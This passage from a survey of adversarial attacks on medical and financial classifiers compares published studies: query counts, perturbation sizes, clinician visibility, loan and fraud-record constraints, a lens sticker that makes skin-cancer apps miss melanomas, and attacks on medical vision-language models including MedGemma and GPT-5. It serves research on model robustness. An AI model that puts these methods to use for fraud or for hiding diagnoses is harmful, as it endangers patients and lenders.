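The argument is that successive attempts get closer together. Once they are less than m/s apart, the surrogate's scores can't change enough between them to alter its label. The surrogate mislabels the new attempt, so it must give the previous attempt the same wrong label. But it has learned to label the previous attempt as the target does, so the target must have mislabeled that attempt too, and the attack had already succeeded.

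Chistyakova and Pautov set r to 0.125 and t to 0.99. If we assume, for illustration, that s is 10 and m is 0.1, the bound is 252 rounds. Their budget of 500 queries leaves only about 200 after the initial 300, so an attack that is guaranteed to succeed eventually may not succeed within the budget.

The requirement that the surrogate can always be fooled is also very strong. If no change within the search region would fool the target, the surrogate would keep learning the correct label for each failed attempt until nothing in the region fooled it either. The requirement would then no longer be met, and the guarantee would no longer apply. An attacker can check the requirement during a run but can't know beforehand that it will hold. Chistyakova and Pautov list weakening it as future work.

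In their label-only tests on 100 ImageNet images per model, the attack succeeded on every image, averaging 488 queries on ResNet-50 and 489 on ViT-B. After a success, the attack restarts in a smaller region and uses the remaining queries to look for a closer example, so these averages don't show how soon it first succeeded. Each image needs its own initial 300 queries, so attacking more images doesn't reduce the number of queries per image.

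Chistyakova and Pautov's method had an average L∞ change of 0.153 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, the closest rival, and 0.361 for the L∞ version of HopSkipJump. The 0.153 average is about three times the limit of 0.05 in the DPAttack tests, where DPAttack succeeded on 83.5% of images within 300 queries. It also exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, so the experiments may not exactly match the setting of the proof. Chistyakova and Pautov didn't compare their method with RayS, ADBA or DPAttack.

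## How small the change to an image or a financial record must be

Most of the ImageNet tests above limited the L∞ change to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Chistyakova and Pautov's average change was 0.153, or 39 levels.

Medical studies have used limits both far below and far above 13 brightness levels. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked models that identify types of kidney and stomach cancer from tissue images. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) covers chest X-rays, and *Evaluating Retinal Disease Diagnosis with an Interpretable Lightweight CNN Model* (2023) covers retinal scans. The models in *RobMedNAS* (2024) turn MRI scans into simulated CT images, so they aren't classifiers, but the noise is the same kind.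 The table converts the limits into brightness levels, assuming they all use the 0–1 scale.

| Images | Source | L∞ limit | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | 0.00025 to 0.0015 | 0.06 to 0.4 |
| Retina, chest and tissue | Bortsova and colleagues | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* | 0.021 | 5.4 |
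| Everyday photographs | Most ImageNet tests above | 0.05 | 13 |
| Retinal scans | *Evaluating Retinal Disease Diagnosis with an Interpretable Lightweight CNN Model* | about 0.1 | 26 |
| MRI scans | *RobMedNAS* | 0.15 | 38 |

The changes in the first row are smaller than one brightness level. The usual image format stores only whole levels, so saving the altered image would round every value back to the original. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the model.

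### Smaller changes take more queries

A tighter limit on the change leaves fewer altered images that fool the model, so an attack usually needs more queries to find one. With a fixed query budget, the attack fails more often, as GSBA^K did on ImageNet. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that Square Attack changed ResNet-50's prediction for 24% of tissue images at a limit of 0.0015 and 6% at 0.00025.

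An attacker can also use queries to shrink a change that already works. Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024), in *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, added random noise to a whole medical image until the label changed, then repeatedly reduced the set of altered pixels while still fooling the model. Of 50,176 pixels, an average of 30 remained altered on chest X-rays, 18 on skin lesions and 11 on retinal photographs. Most of the reduction came in the first 400 rounds, and each round needs at least one query. The remaining pixels could take any color, so a change with a tiny L0 (the number of altered pixels) may still appear as scattered, visible dots. The researchers didn't test whether clinicians would notice them.

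The trade-off between the number of queries and the size of the change also appears with records. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, attacked models that predict deaths in intensive care. Against one of these models, Boundary Attack used about 900 queries per record and HopSkipJump about 119,000. HopSkipJump generally ended closer to the original record in L2 distance. But its query counts were nearly the same for every model on this data, so they probably reflect how long the researchers let it run more than how many queries it needed.

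### Whether clinicians can see the change

Some researchers judged by eye whether the changes were visible. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* calls its X-ray changes imperceptible, and *RobMedNAS* describes noise of 38 levels as too subtle for human eyes.

Others infer invisibility from a formula. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (2025) uses two cut-offs from earlier work. One is a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 40 decibels, where

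PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1/d)

and d is the root-mean-square change on a 0–1 scale. If every value changes by 0.01, the PSNR is exactly 40. If every value changes by 0.05, it is 26. By this measure, Bortsova and colleagues' attacks are at the edge of visibility, and an ImageNet attack that uses its full budget everywhere is well past it.

The other cut-off is a structural similarity index (SSIM) above 0.985, where 1 means two images are identical. *VSF-Med* (2025), a test suite for medical models that read images and text, sets a much lower threshold for "imperceptibility", at 0.85. As written, its rule requires an SSIM of 0.85 or less, which would exclude the least visible changes. One of the test suite's alterations is a checkerboard of gray squares, each 32 pixels wide.

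A few studies did ask clinicians whether they could see the noise. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed one doctor three tissue images with noise at 50 different strengths. They estimated that noise built against a ResNet became detectable at 0.19 on the 0–1 scale (about 48 levels out of 255), and noise built against a vision transformer (ViT) at 0.13 (about 33 levels). One doctor and three images are a weak basis for a threshold, and the fine texture of tissue may hide noise that would be visible on a smoother image.

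In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report that two standard white-box attacks left visible noise on X-rays. Their own white-box attack redraws the X-ray with an image generator instead of adding noise. A clinician's reading of the altered images stayed the same in 95.9% of cases for single-condition classification and 73.8% for multi-disease classification. Pal and colleagues argue that a changed prediction is a genuine model failure only if the clinical reading stays the same. By that standard, about a quarter of their multi-disease images can't be counted as model failures.

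The average SSIM of these redrawn images was 0.908, below the 0.985 threshold, even though the redrawing usually preserved the diagnosis. A change can be visible without affecting the diagnosis, so studies need to measure both visibility and diagnostic effect. The rating scale that three medical interns used in *When Background Matters* partly does this, since a score of 3 out of 5 means the change is noticeable but the image is still readable.

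In a larger test by Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, five breast radiologists viewed a mixture of real and altered mammograms and spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. After they had studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, two of the five became worse at recognizing real mammograms. The alterations inserted or removed cancerous tissue, so the results don't apply to faint noise. If an attacker erases a tumor, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the altered image, even though the patient still has cancer.

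None of these three groups showed clinicians images from a query-based attack. Square Attack and RayS change whole blocks of pixels, and blocks may be easier to see than fine noise of the same L∞ size. We therefore don't know whether a radiologist would notice the kind of changes that let these attacks succeed with few queries on ImageNet.

Whether a change is visible matters only if someone looks at the image before the model's answer takes effect, but software can also check for changes. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that larger changes to cancer images fooled models more often but were also easier for automatic detectors to catch.

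### Why a small norm is not enough for records

An altered record can be very close to the original and still be impossible. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, ran three standard attacks on a model trained on 1,000 German loan applications. Without extra rules, 87.0% of the values HopSkipJump produced were unrealistic, compared with 47.6% for Boundary Attack and 1.6% for ZOO.

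Cartella and colleagues corrected invalid values during the attack. They rounded whole-number fields, replaced negative amounts with zero and forced yes/no fields to 0 or 1. A category such as the purpose of the loan has one column for each option. They set the column with the highest value to 1 and the others to 0, so that a loan could not be 60% for a car and 40% for furniture.

Applicants also have no control over some fields. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a borrower can influence the stated income and the loan's amount, purpose and term, but can't edit credit-bureau records or the lender's internal scores.

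Correcting fields one at a time doesn't preserve the relations between them. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) criticizes several earlier attacks for ignoring these relations. If the relations aren't written down, an attacker may be able to learn them from data, as *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes.

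### A loan application with a linked field

The monthly installment on a standard loan depends on three other fields. Zeng and colleagues use the usual formula:

installment = amount × r × (1 + r)^t / [(1 + r)^t − 1]

Here r is the monthly interest rate and t is the term in months. Suppose an applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, so r is 0.01 and the installment is $332.14. An attack then lowers the amount to $9,500.

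| Field | Original | Invalid record | Valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Annual interest | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Installment | $332.14 | $332.14 | $315.54 |

A lender who recalculates the installment will immediately reject a record in which it doesn't match the other loan terms. But an attack that minimizes only L0 or L2 will select that invalid record over a valid one, because changing one field instead of two keeps it closer to the original. If the model also uses the ratio of the installment to the applicant's income, a valid record has to update that ratio as well.

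Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of applying rules during a white-box attack on a neural network trained on Lending Club loans. When they ran the attack without rules and discarded invalid records afterward, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. Recalculating the installment after every step raised the average to 2,071, and also leaving alone the fields that a borrower can't change raised it to 2,832.3.

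The attacks in the last two tests changed almost the same number of predictions, roughly 2,830 each. In the earlier test, about a quarter of the successful records broke some other rule. Restricting the attack to the borrower's own fields removed those errors, which is why the attacker with fewer options did better. The low figure of 3.7 therefore came from a badly designed attack, and the model was not robust.

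The same restriction had the opposite effect on a set of online card payments. Valid successes fell from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on fields that the attacker couldn't edit.

### A norm that counts what staff check

Cartella and colleagues also replaced the usual distance with one based on the chance that staff will notice a change. It multiplies the change to each field by a weight before calculating the norm:

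weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

For each field, h is 1 if staff check it and 0 if they don't, and v is its importance to the model. The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, set how much checking and importance count. With both at 0.5 and some invented importance values, the weights are:

| Field | h | v | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and important | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Checked but unimportant | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
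| Unchecked and unimportant | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Unchecked but important | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

A change to an important field that staff don't check counts one-nineteenth as much as the same change to an important field that they do check. This pushes the attack toward unchecked fields that influence the model. Unimportant unchecked fields get a fairly high weight because changing them achieves little.

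Using the weighted norm reduced the number of checked fields that Boundary Attack altered from 592 to 214 across the 82 attacked applications, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. The reduction was much smaller for the other two attacks, at about 16% each.

These figures depend on how many fields staff would check. Cartella and colleagues assumed 10 of the 20, and they didn't show the altered applications to any loan officers. In one of their examples, changing only the checking account entry, from a small balance to no account, cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and got the loan approved. They call such changes highly imperceptible, but a bank that held the account would know the entry was false.

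### Coherence and consistency

A record can satisfy every written rule and still look strange, for example if an attack raises a person's weight by 20 kilograms but leaves their body mass index unchanged. Itzhakev and colleagues correct inconsistent fields during the attack. When a field has no exact formula, they train a regression model on genuine records to predict it from all the other fields, then replace the old value with the prediction.

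They then use two detectors to test the finished record's coherence by comparing it with genuine records from the class that the model now assigns it to. For example, they would compare an altered loan application that gets approved with real approved applications, because it may still look normal among the declined ones. One detector, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild genuine records and flags those that it rebuilds badly. The other, an isolation forest, flags records that are easy to separate from the rest.

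One test of consistency uses SHAP, which estimates how much each field pushed a prediction up or down. A record counts as suspicious if any field's contribution falls outside the range for genuine records in the same class.

Detection rates varied widely. The SHAP test flagged 29.0% of the intensive-care records that Boundary Attack altered to fool one model, but 0.1% of those altered to fool another. On a set of Twitter accounts, the two detectors caught all of Boundary Attack's records, but in one of the two classes they caught none of HopSkipJump's. Even records with a small L2 change were often detectable. The study used no financial data, however. An unusual record isn't necessarily false, so a lender who used these tests as a defense would also flag some honest applicants with uncommon circumstances.

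### How one altered payment spreads

Fraud models often use totals and averages that the system calculates from many payments. A fraudster can't edit these directly. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and academia, trace how changing a payment affects these totals and averages.

Suppose $1,200 has been charged to a stolen card in the past hour, including the current $100 payment. If the fraudster cuts the payment to $50, the hourly total falls to $1,150, and any ratio based on that total changes too. Delaying the payment changes which earlier payments fall within the past 24 hours. Switching to another stolen card can reset the card's payment count to 1.

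An attack that edits the model's inputs directly could raise a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. To reach that count with real payments, the fraudster would have to add seven payments or move seven into the period, which would also change those payments' features. A small change to the inputs may therefore be impossible in practice, while one simple action, such as using a new card, can change dozens of inputs at once.

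Melo and colleagues measure the size of an attack by its cost to the fraudster. After interviewing fraud experts, they gave each change a cost score, with a maximum total of 100. A false network address scores 3 and a false location scores 4. Changing the time scores up to 18, and changing the amount scores up to 26. A new card number scores 33, or 49 if all the other card details change too. Melo and colleagues describe these values as illustrative, and another company's experts might choose different ones.

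### When an applicant really repays a debt

Suppose the declined applicant from the first loan example really pays off enough debt to lower the figure from 0.52 to 0.50, and the lender approves the loan. The decision has changed after a small change to the record, which is still valid.

One common definition of an attack, used in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), requires a changed prediction, a change to the record below a set size, and a new record that obeys the rules of the domain. The definition doesn't require the new record to be false.

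A change to a financial record that flips the model's decision may not be an attack, because the right decision may have changed too. Someone with less debt is usually more likely to repay, so the model has responded as the lender intended. Any cut-off leaves some applicants just below it, and a small real improvement in their finances will get them approved. Lenders can use the same calculation to tell declined applicants what would have got them approved. Cartella and colleagues cite earlier work that treats altered records as explanations of this kind.

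The second answer is better if the debt is really gone. But an applicant could learn from repeated queries that a cut of 0.02 is enough, repay exactly that much, and borrow it again the day after approval. Every statement on the form would be true, but the lender's risk would be unchanged. This fits the definition of an adversarial example, because the prediction changed while the correct answer stayed the same.

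Researchers can rarely make this distinction in their data, because nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. They usually assume the right answer stays the same when a record is changed. Some of the 2,832 valid records in Zeng and colleagues' test may therefore describe changes a borrower could honestly make, such as asking for a smaller loan.

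## Evidence from clinical classifiers

Research models that read medical images take roughly as many queries to fool as models that classify everyday photographs. Few studies allow a direct comparison, because many don't limit how much the image can be changed, don't query the model, or don't report the number of queries. Evidence from products in use is even scarcer, and the main test of diagnostic apps relied on a transfer attack.

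### Ultrasound scans and photographs

*Semantic-Aware Adaptive Binary Search for Hard-Label Black-Box Attack* (Ma, Lucke and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on five research models that classify breast ultrasound scans as benign or malignant. The attacks used only the model's predicted label, could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 and were limited to 10,000 queries per scan. They targeted only scans that the model had classified correctly, which for ResNet-50 was about 580 of the 700 test scans.

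Ma and colleagues argue that medical images take more queries than photographs. The five scans they show, on which RayS needed an extremely large number of queries, are exceptions. Liu and colleagues ran RayS on ImageNet photographs with the same L∞ limit, against two of the same network types. The means and medians in the table cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Images | Query budget | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
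|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Breast ultrasound | 10,000 | 99.8% | 412 | 249 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 5,000 | 100.0% | 522 | 263 |
| DenseNet-121 | Breast ultrasound | 10,000 | 99.5% | 619 | 384 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2,000 | 96.5% | 423 | 278 |

The scans took slightly fewer queries than the photographs on ResNet-50 and more on DenseNet-121. The last row excludes some hard photographs because its query budget is smaller, but including them would barely change the median. These gaps are modest compared with the more than twofold difference between published mean query counts for RayS on ResNet-50 with ImageNet.

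RayS succeeded on almost every scan, even though these models have only two labels, which might have made them harder to attack. One possible reason is that the models were only 81% to 88% accurate, so many scans probably lay close to the decision boundary. DenseNet-121, the most accurate of the five, took the most queries to attack. Apart from VGG-16, the more accurate models took more queries, although five models are too few to establish a rule. A commercial model more accurate than these might therefore take more queries.

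The choice of attack mattered much more than the kind of image. On the ultrasound version of ResNet-50, two older label-only methods, OPT and Sign-OPT, succeeded on only 33.7% and 24.8% of scans within 10,000 queries.

Ma and colleagues call their altered scans imperceptible but report no check by clinicians. The scans' average PSNR was about 28 decibels, well below the 40-decibel cut-off for invisibility.

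### A coarser search saves queries

Like ADBA, the modified search saves queries by measuring distances to the boundary less precisely than RayS. Ma and colleagues start with a tolerance of 0.1, instead of RayS's fixed 0.001, and make it ten times finer as the change approaches the limit. They also use a separate network to outline the tumor and the breast tissue, so the search can skip some blocks of pixels elsewhere in the scan.

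The table compares versions of the search on ResNet-50. The last column counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries, a correction calculated here from the published success rates.

| Search | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, tolerance 0.001 | 99.83% | 249 | 412 | 428 |
| RayS, tolerance 0.01 | 99.83% | 206 | 346 | 362 |
| RayS, tolerance 0.1 | 99.15% | 159 | 299 | 382 |
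| RayS with the tissue outline | 99.83% | 238 | 396 | 412 |
| Changing tolerance | 99.83% | 176 | 323 | 340 |
| Changing tolerance and outline | 99.83% | 170 | 313 | 330 |

Most of the saving comes from lower precision. Just setting RayS's tolerance to 0.01 achieves two-thirds of the full method's reduction in the mean, with no loss of success. The tissue outline alone reduces the mean by only 4%, and using it requires a network that can find breast tissue in a scan.

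The full method is faster than a fixed tolerance of 0.1 when we include failed attacks. The fixed tolerance is fastest if we count only successes, but it fails on about four more scans. The full method helps most on difficult scans. The share that needed more than 400 queries fell from 29.5% with RayS to 15.7%, and the share that needed more than 600 fell from 15.0% to 9.6%.

### Tissue images within 50 queries

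Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on PathMNIST, a public set of tissue images that are only 28 × 28 pixels. The table gives success rates for attacks with a budget of 50 queries. Each test used 200 images, and the L∞ limit was probably 0.05, as in the other tests in the table.

| Images and model | Values per image | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed tiles | DPAttack, self-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, simple network | 2,352 | 21.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
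| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3,072 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 3,072 | 13.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |

DPAttack did much worse on tissue images than on ImageNet photographs, but about as well as on CIFAR-10, whose everyday photographs are nearly as small as the tissue images. The low success rate is therefore probably due more to image size than to medical content. The rate is also within the range for larger photographs, since the self-tuning version succeeded on only 18.5% of ImageNet images against some other networks.

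With fixed tiles, DPAttack needed about 124 queries per success on tissue and 66 on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

Both the images and the model differ greatly from what a pathology laboratory would use. A full tissue slide has far more pixels than these thumbnails. The target was a basic type of network that, unlike most image classifiers, doesn't scan an image with small filters. The result is evidence that DPAttack can work on medical images, but it is weak evidence of how many queries an attack on a commercial pathology system would take.

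### Heart rhythms under four query limits

Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, attacked a research model that classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model was about 91% accurate at sorting them into four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and recordings too noisy to read.

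The researchers used HopSkipJump to run targeted attacks. For each ECG, they randomly picked a second one with a different label. The attack started from the second ECG and moved toward the first while keeping the second one's label. They ran a separate batch for each query limit and measured how close the altered ECG came to the original.

| Query limit | ECGs | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Smallest L2 |
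|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 43.9 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Using six times as many queries cut the median distance by about half, but going from 2,500 to 5,000 barely changed it. Each batch used different ECGs, and the 10,000-query batch had only 19, so chance may explain some of the differences.

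The study reports no success rate because it did not limit the size of the perturbation and every attack started from an ECG that already had the label the attacker wanted.

Nemoto and colleagues judged the changes by eye. In each batch, the altered ECG closest to its original had an L2 distance below 10 and looked practically the same. One of these changed the model's classification from "other" to "normal", which could hide a heart problem. They were unsure whether changes with an L2 distance above 10 would go unnoticed. Even after 15,000 queries, the median distance was almost 20, so more than half of the altered ECGs were still above 10. They conclude that anyone able to make thousands of queries could produce an altered ECG that looks unchanged, but their results support this only for the recordings that were easiest to attack. They recommend that cardiologists check the altered ECGs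 in future work.

We can't compare these distances with those for photographs, because the study gives neither the scale nor the number of values in each recording.

### Models that answer questions about scans

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Researchers can attack it like a classifier if the question is multiple choice. The model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and scores every possible next token. When the answer has to be a single letter, a score-based attack can use the scores for A, B, C and so on as confidence scores.

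*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on two sizes of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and on a general-purpose Qwen model. The attack estimates gradients from the scores and favors broad patterns over fine ones, much as some attacks on photographs do. It changed more than 40% of the previously correct answers to questions about images, including radiology scans, tissue samples and ECGs.

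The abstract gives no query budget, perturbation size or number of questions, so we can tell from the 40% figure that such an attack can work, but not how fast it is.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. They came from MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. A model may answer some hard questions correctly by a narrow margin or by luck, and a small change to the image could easily reverse those answers. A model reading a routine scan might be more certain of its answer.

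Attacks that could change colors succeeded more often than attacks that could change only brightness, which have fewer values to adjust. The brightness-only result is more realistic for X-rays because colored noise on a gray image would look suspicious.

The study argues that keeping a model's weights secret isn't enough to protect it, and recommends monitoring the scores the system reveals. A hospital could also withhold the scores. An attacker who saw only the chosen letter would need a label-only method, which would probably take more queries.

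MedFocusLeak, the attack in *When Background Matters*, avoids this problem because it is a transfer attack. It alters parts of the image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and is designed to draw the model's attention to them and away from the diseased area so that the model gives a wrong but medically plausible answer.

The researchers tested MedFocusLeak on six kinds of medical image. The table shows their measure of attack success for six target models, where a higher score is better for the attacker. It also shows the scores of the best of the five rival attacks on each target and of one rival, FOA-Attack.

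| Target | MedFocusLeak | Best rival | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| InternVL-8B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| QwenVL-7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

MedFocusLeak did considerably worse on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, than on three of the four research models. It did worst on the fourth, MedVLM-R1, so commercial models aren't always the hardest targets. Tests on research models can still be misleading. FOA-Attack scored between 0.62 and 0.72 on the three easiest targets but almost never worked on GPT-5.

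Most of MedFocusLeak's 0.47 on GPT-5 is likely due to the altered images. If GPT-5 often got these questions wrong without any attack, FOA-Attack would probably have scored higher than 0.07.

*When Background Matters* also scores how similar the altered images are to the originals and multiplies that score by the success measure. MedFocusLeak had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for FOA-Attack and 0.83 for the closest rival. Its combined score on GPT-5 is 0.47 × 0.85, or 0.40. The combined score rewards attacks that change the image less, but an attack that often succeeds with obvious changes can score the same as one that rarely succeeds with faint changes.

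### Three skin cancer apps

Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, tested three apps that anyone could download: DermoApp, SkiniveMD and Blemish Types. DermoApp only classifies photographs as melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, or not melanoma. Blemish Types sorts them into seven categories, and SkiniveMD, which is meant for health professionals, covers more than 50 skin conditions.

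Oda and Takemoto attacked the apps by placing a transparent sticker with a faint pattern over the camera lens. The pattern is a universal perturbation because it affects every photograph the camera takes. They made eleven patterns, each with a different research model as the surrogate, and did not query the apps while designing the patterns. A query-based attack would have been slow on two of the apps, SkiniveMD and Blemish Types, which took two to three minutes per image.

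To avoid testing on patients, the researchers displayed public images of melanomas and ordinary moles on a monitor and pointed the camera at the screen. The table shows how often the apps were wrong with and without the sticker. The ranges cover the eleven patterns. The last column uses only images that the app had classified correctly without the sticker, which is the usual way to calculate a success rate.

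| App and images | Number | Wrong without sticker | Wrong with sticker | Correct at first | Of these, wrong with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp, melanomas | 100 | 33% | 70–86% | 67 | 60–81% |
| SkiniveMD, melanomas | 20 | 60% | 60–85% | 8 | 25–88% |
| Blemish Types, melanomas | 20 | 15% | 50–70% | 17 | 41–65% |
| DermoApp, moles | 50 | 8% | 6–26% | 46 | 2–24% |
| SkiniveMD, moles | 20 | 25% | 10–25% | 15 | 0–27% |
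| Blemish Types, moles | 20 | 15% | 5–25% | 17 | 0–18% |

Oda and Takemoto summarize their success rates on melanoma images as 50% to 80%, counting every wrong answer, including those that the apps gave without the sticker. Including these errors raises the rate most for SkiniveMD, which missed 12 of 20 melanomas with nothing on the lens. Two of the eleven patterns left its error rate unchanged at 60%.

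The evidence is strongest for DermoApp. It misjudged 33 of the 100 melanoma images without the sticker and at least 70 with each pattern, an increase too large to be chance. Blemish Types also made many more errors with every pattern, but it was tested on only 20 melanoma images. SkiniveMD's highest error rate, 88%, comes from misjudging seven of eight images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

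Reporting only the best of eleven patterns would exaggerate what an attacker could expect, but an attacker could have picked a good one in advance. The pattern that had transferred best between research models changed 76% of the initially correct melanoma results on DermoApp, 88% on SkiniveMD and 53% on Blemish Types.

### How repeated photographs affect the error rate

Oda and Takemoto photographed each image up to three times. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, they counted the app as wrong if any of its answers was wrong. This rule makes errors look more common than they would be for someone who takes one photograph. If the app is wrong on a share p of single photographs, and the photographs are independent, the chance of at least one error in three is

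1 − (1 − p)³

If three photographs of the same image gave independent results, a rate of 38% per photograph would produce DermoApp's 76%, and 22% would produce Blemish Types' 53%. The true rates per photograph are probably higher, because the camera was in a fixed position and the three photographs are likely to get similar answers. Some images may also have had fewer than three trials.

The same rule seems to apply to the tests without the sticker, so it doesn't explain why errors became more common with the sticker on. SkiniveMD's answers were unstable, so Oda and Takemoto used the most frequent answer instead. SkiniveMD's results therefore aren't inflated in this way, but they come from the fewest melanoma images.

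### The sticker hid melanomas

The sticker made the apps miss melanomas but had little effect on how they classified moles. With the pattern that had transferred best between research models, DermoApp recognized 17 of the 100 melanomas, down from 67, and called three of the 50 moles melanoma, down from four. The sticker made the app answer "not melanoma" almost regardless of the image, which is more dangerous for a patient than a bias toward "melanoma". Koga and Takemoto found the opposite pattern in their targeted tests, where universal changes usually produced disease labels more easily than normal ones.

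With the other two apps, a wrong answer may still give the patient a reason to see a doctor, as when an app with many categories mistakes a melanoma for another skin cancer.

Any film over a lens can blur or tint a photograph, so part of the effect might not depend on the pattern. When Oda and Takemoto tried random patterns on their research models, error rates stayed between 15% and 25%, about the same as with no pattern. But they report no test of a random or blank sticker on the apps.

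Such a control would be useful because skin classifiers can be sensitive to noise not designed to fool them. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) added three kinds of noise to skin images: uniform random, Gaussian-masked and confined to particular areas. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, fell by up to 50%.

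Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska call these black-box attacks, and they do work without access to the model. But adding noise doesn't require the model's outputs either, so there is no search to time. The abstract doesn't state how strong the noise was, and its figures are the largest drops observed. These figures are better evidence that the models perform badly on poor images than that an attacker can fool them efficiently.

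### How far the app results apply to patients

On images shown on a monitor, DermoApp was right 75% of the time and SkiniveMD 58%, while their developers report 97% and about 90%. Photographing a screen may have made the images harder to classify, and it is easier to make an app misclassify images that it only just gets right. The sticker might therefore be less effective on real skin. But skin cancer apps also miss many melanomas in ordinary use. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* (2026), a medical review, cites studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk.

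Blemish Types classified 85% of the images correctly, compared with the 70.5% its developer reports. This may be because the app was trained on some of the test images, which came from a widely used public collection. The surrogates were trained on the same collection, so if the apps were too, the attack had an advantage that it would lack against a product trained on private data.

The size of the change is also uncertain. Oda and Takemoto describe slight color shifts that leave the lesion looking much the same, but they give no L2 or L∞ figure for the photographs. Most of the apps don't save the images they analyze, so the published examples come from the device's ordinary camera, and no dermatologist assessed them.

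An attacker would also need access to the phone, or a user willing to put the sticker on. Once attached, the sticker affects every later photograph without further queries. The attack on these apps therefore depends on physical access and a good surrogate, and limiting queries would not stop it.

### The studies compared

The table covers only the tests described in this section, so it omits the QueryWise experiments on copying models. "Not in abstract" means the study's abstract does not give the figure.

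| Study | Target | Access | Size of change | Query budget | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Five research models, breast ultrasound | Label only | L∞ up to 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.5–100% success with RayS and the full method | Correctly classified scans out of 700 |
| Liu and colleagues | One research model, tissue images | Label only | L∞, probably up to 0.05 | 50 | 21–35% success | 200 images |
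| Nemoto and colleagues | One research model, ECGs | Label only | No limit; median L2 of 19.7–42.8 | 2,500 to 15,000 | No success rate at a fixed size | 19 to 97 ECGs per limit |
| Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska | Research models, skin images | No answers needed | Not in abstract | None needed | Accuracy down by up to 23.75% | Not in abstract |
| *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* | Two MedGemma models and one Qwen model | Next-token scores | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Over 40% of correct answers changed | Not in abstract |
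| *When Background Matters* | Four research models and two commercial ones | Transfer | Average similarity of 0.85 | None before the final image | 0.39–0.80 on its own measure | Six kinds of medical image |
| Oda and Takemoto | Three live skin cancer apps | Transfer | Faint sticker; no norm given | None before the final photographs | 25–88% of initially correct melanoma results changed | 67, 8 and 17 melanoma images |

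## Evidence from financial classifiers

Attacks on commercial financial software have succeeded far less often than attacks on research models. Check-reading software misread 17.1% of altered checks, and a production fraud detector accepted 13.6% of altered transactions. In contrast, published attacks on research models that approve credit often succeed more than 95% of the time. Few of these studies report how many queries the attacks used, although a query to a bank costs an attacker much more than a query to an image classifier.

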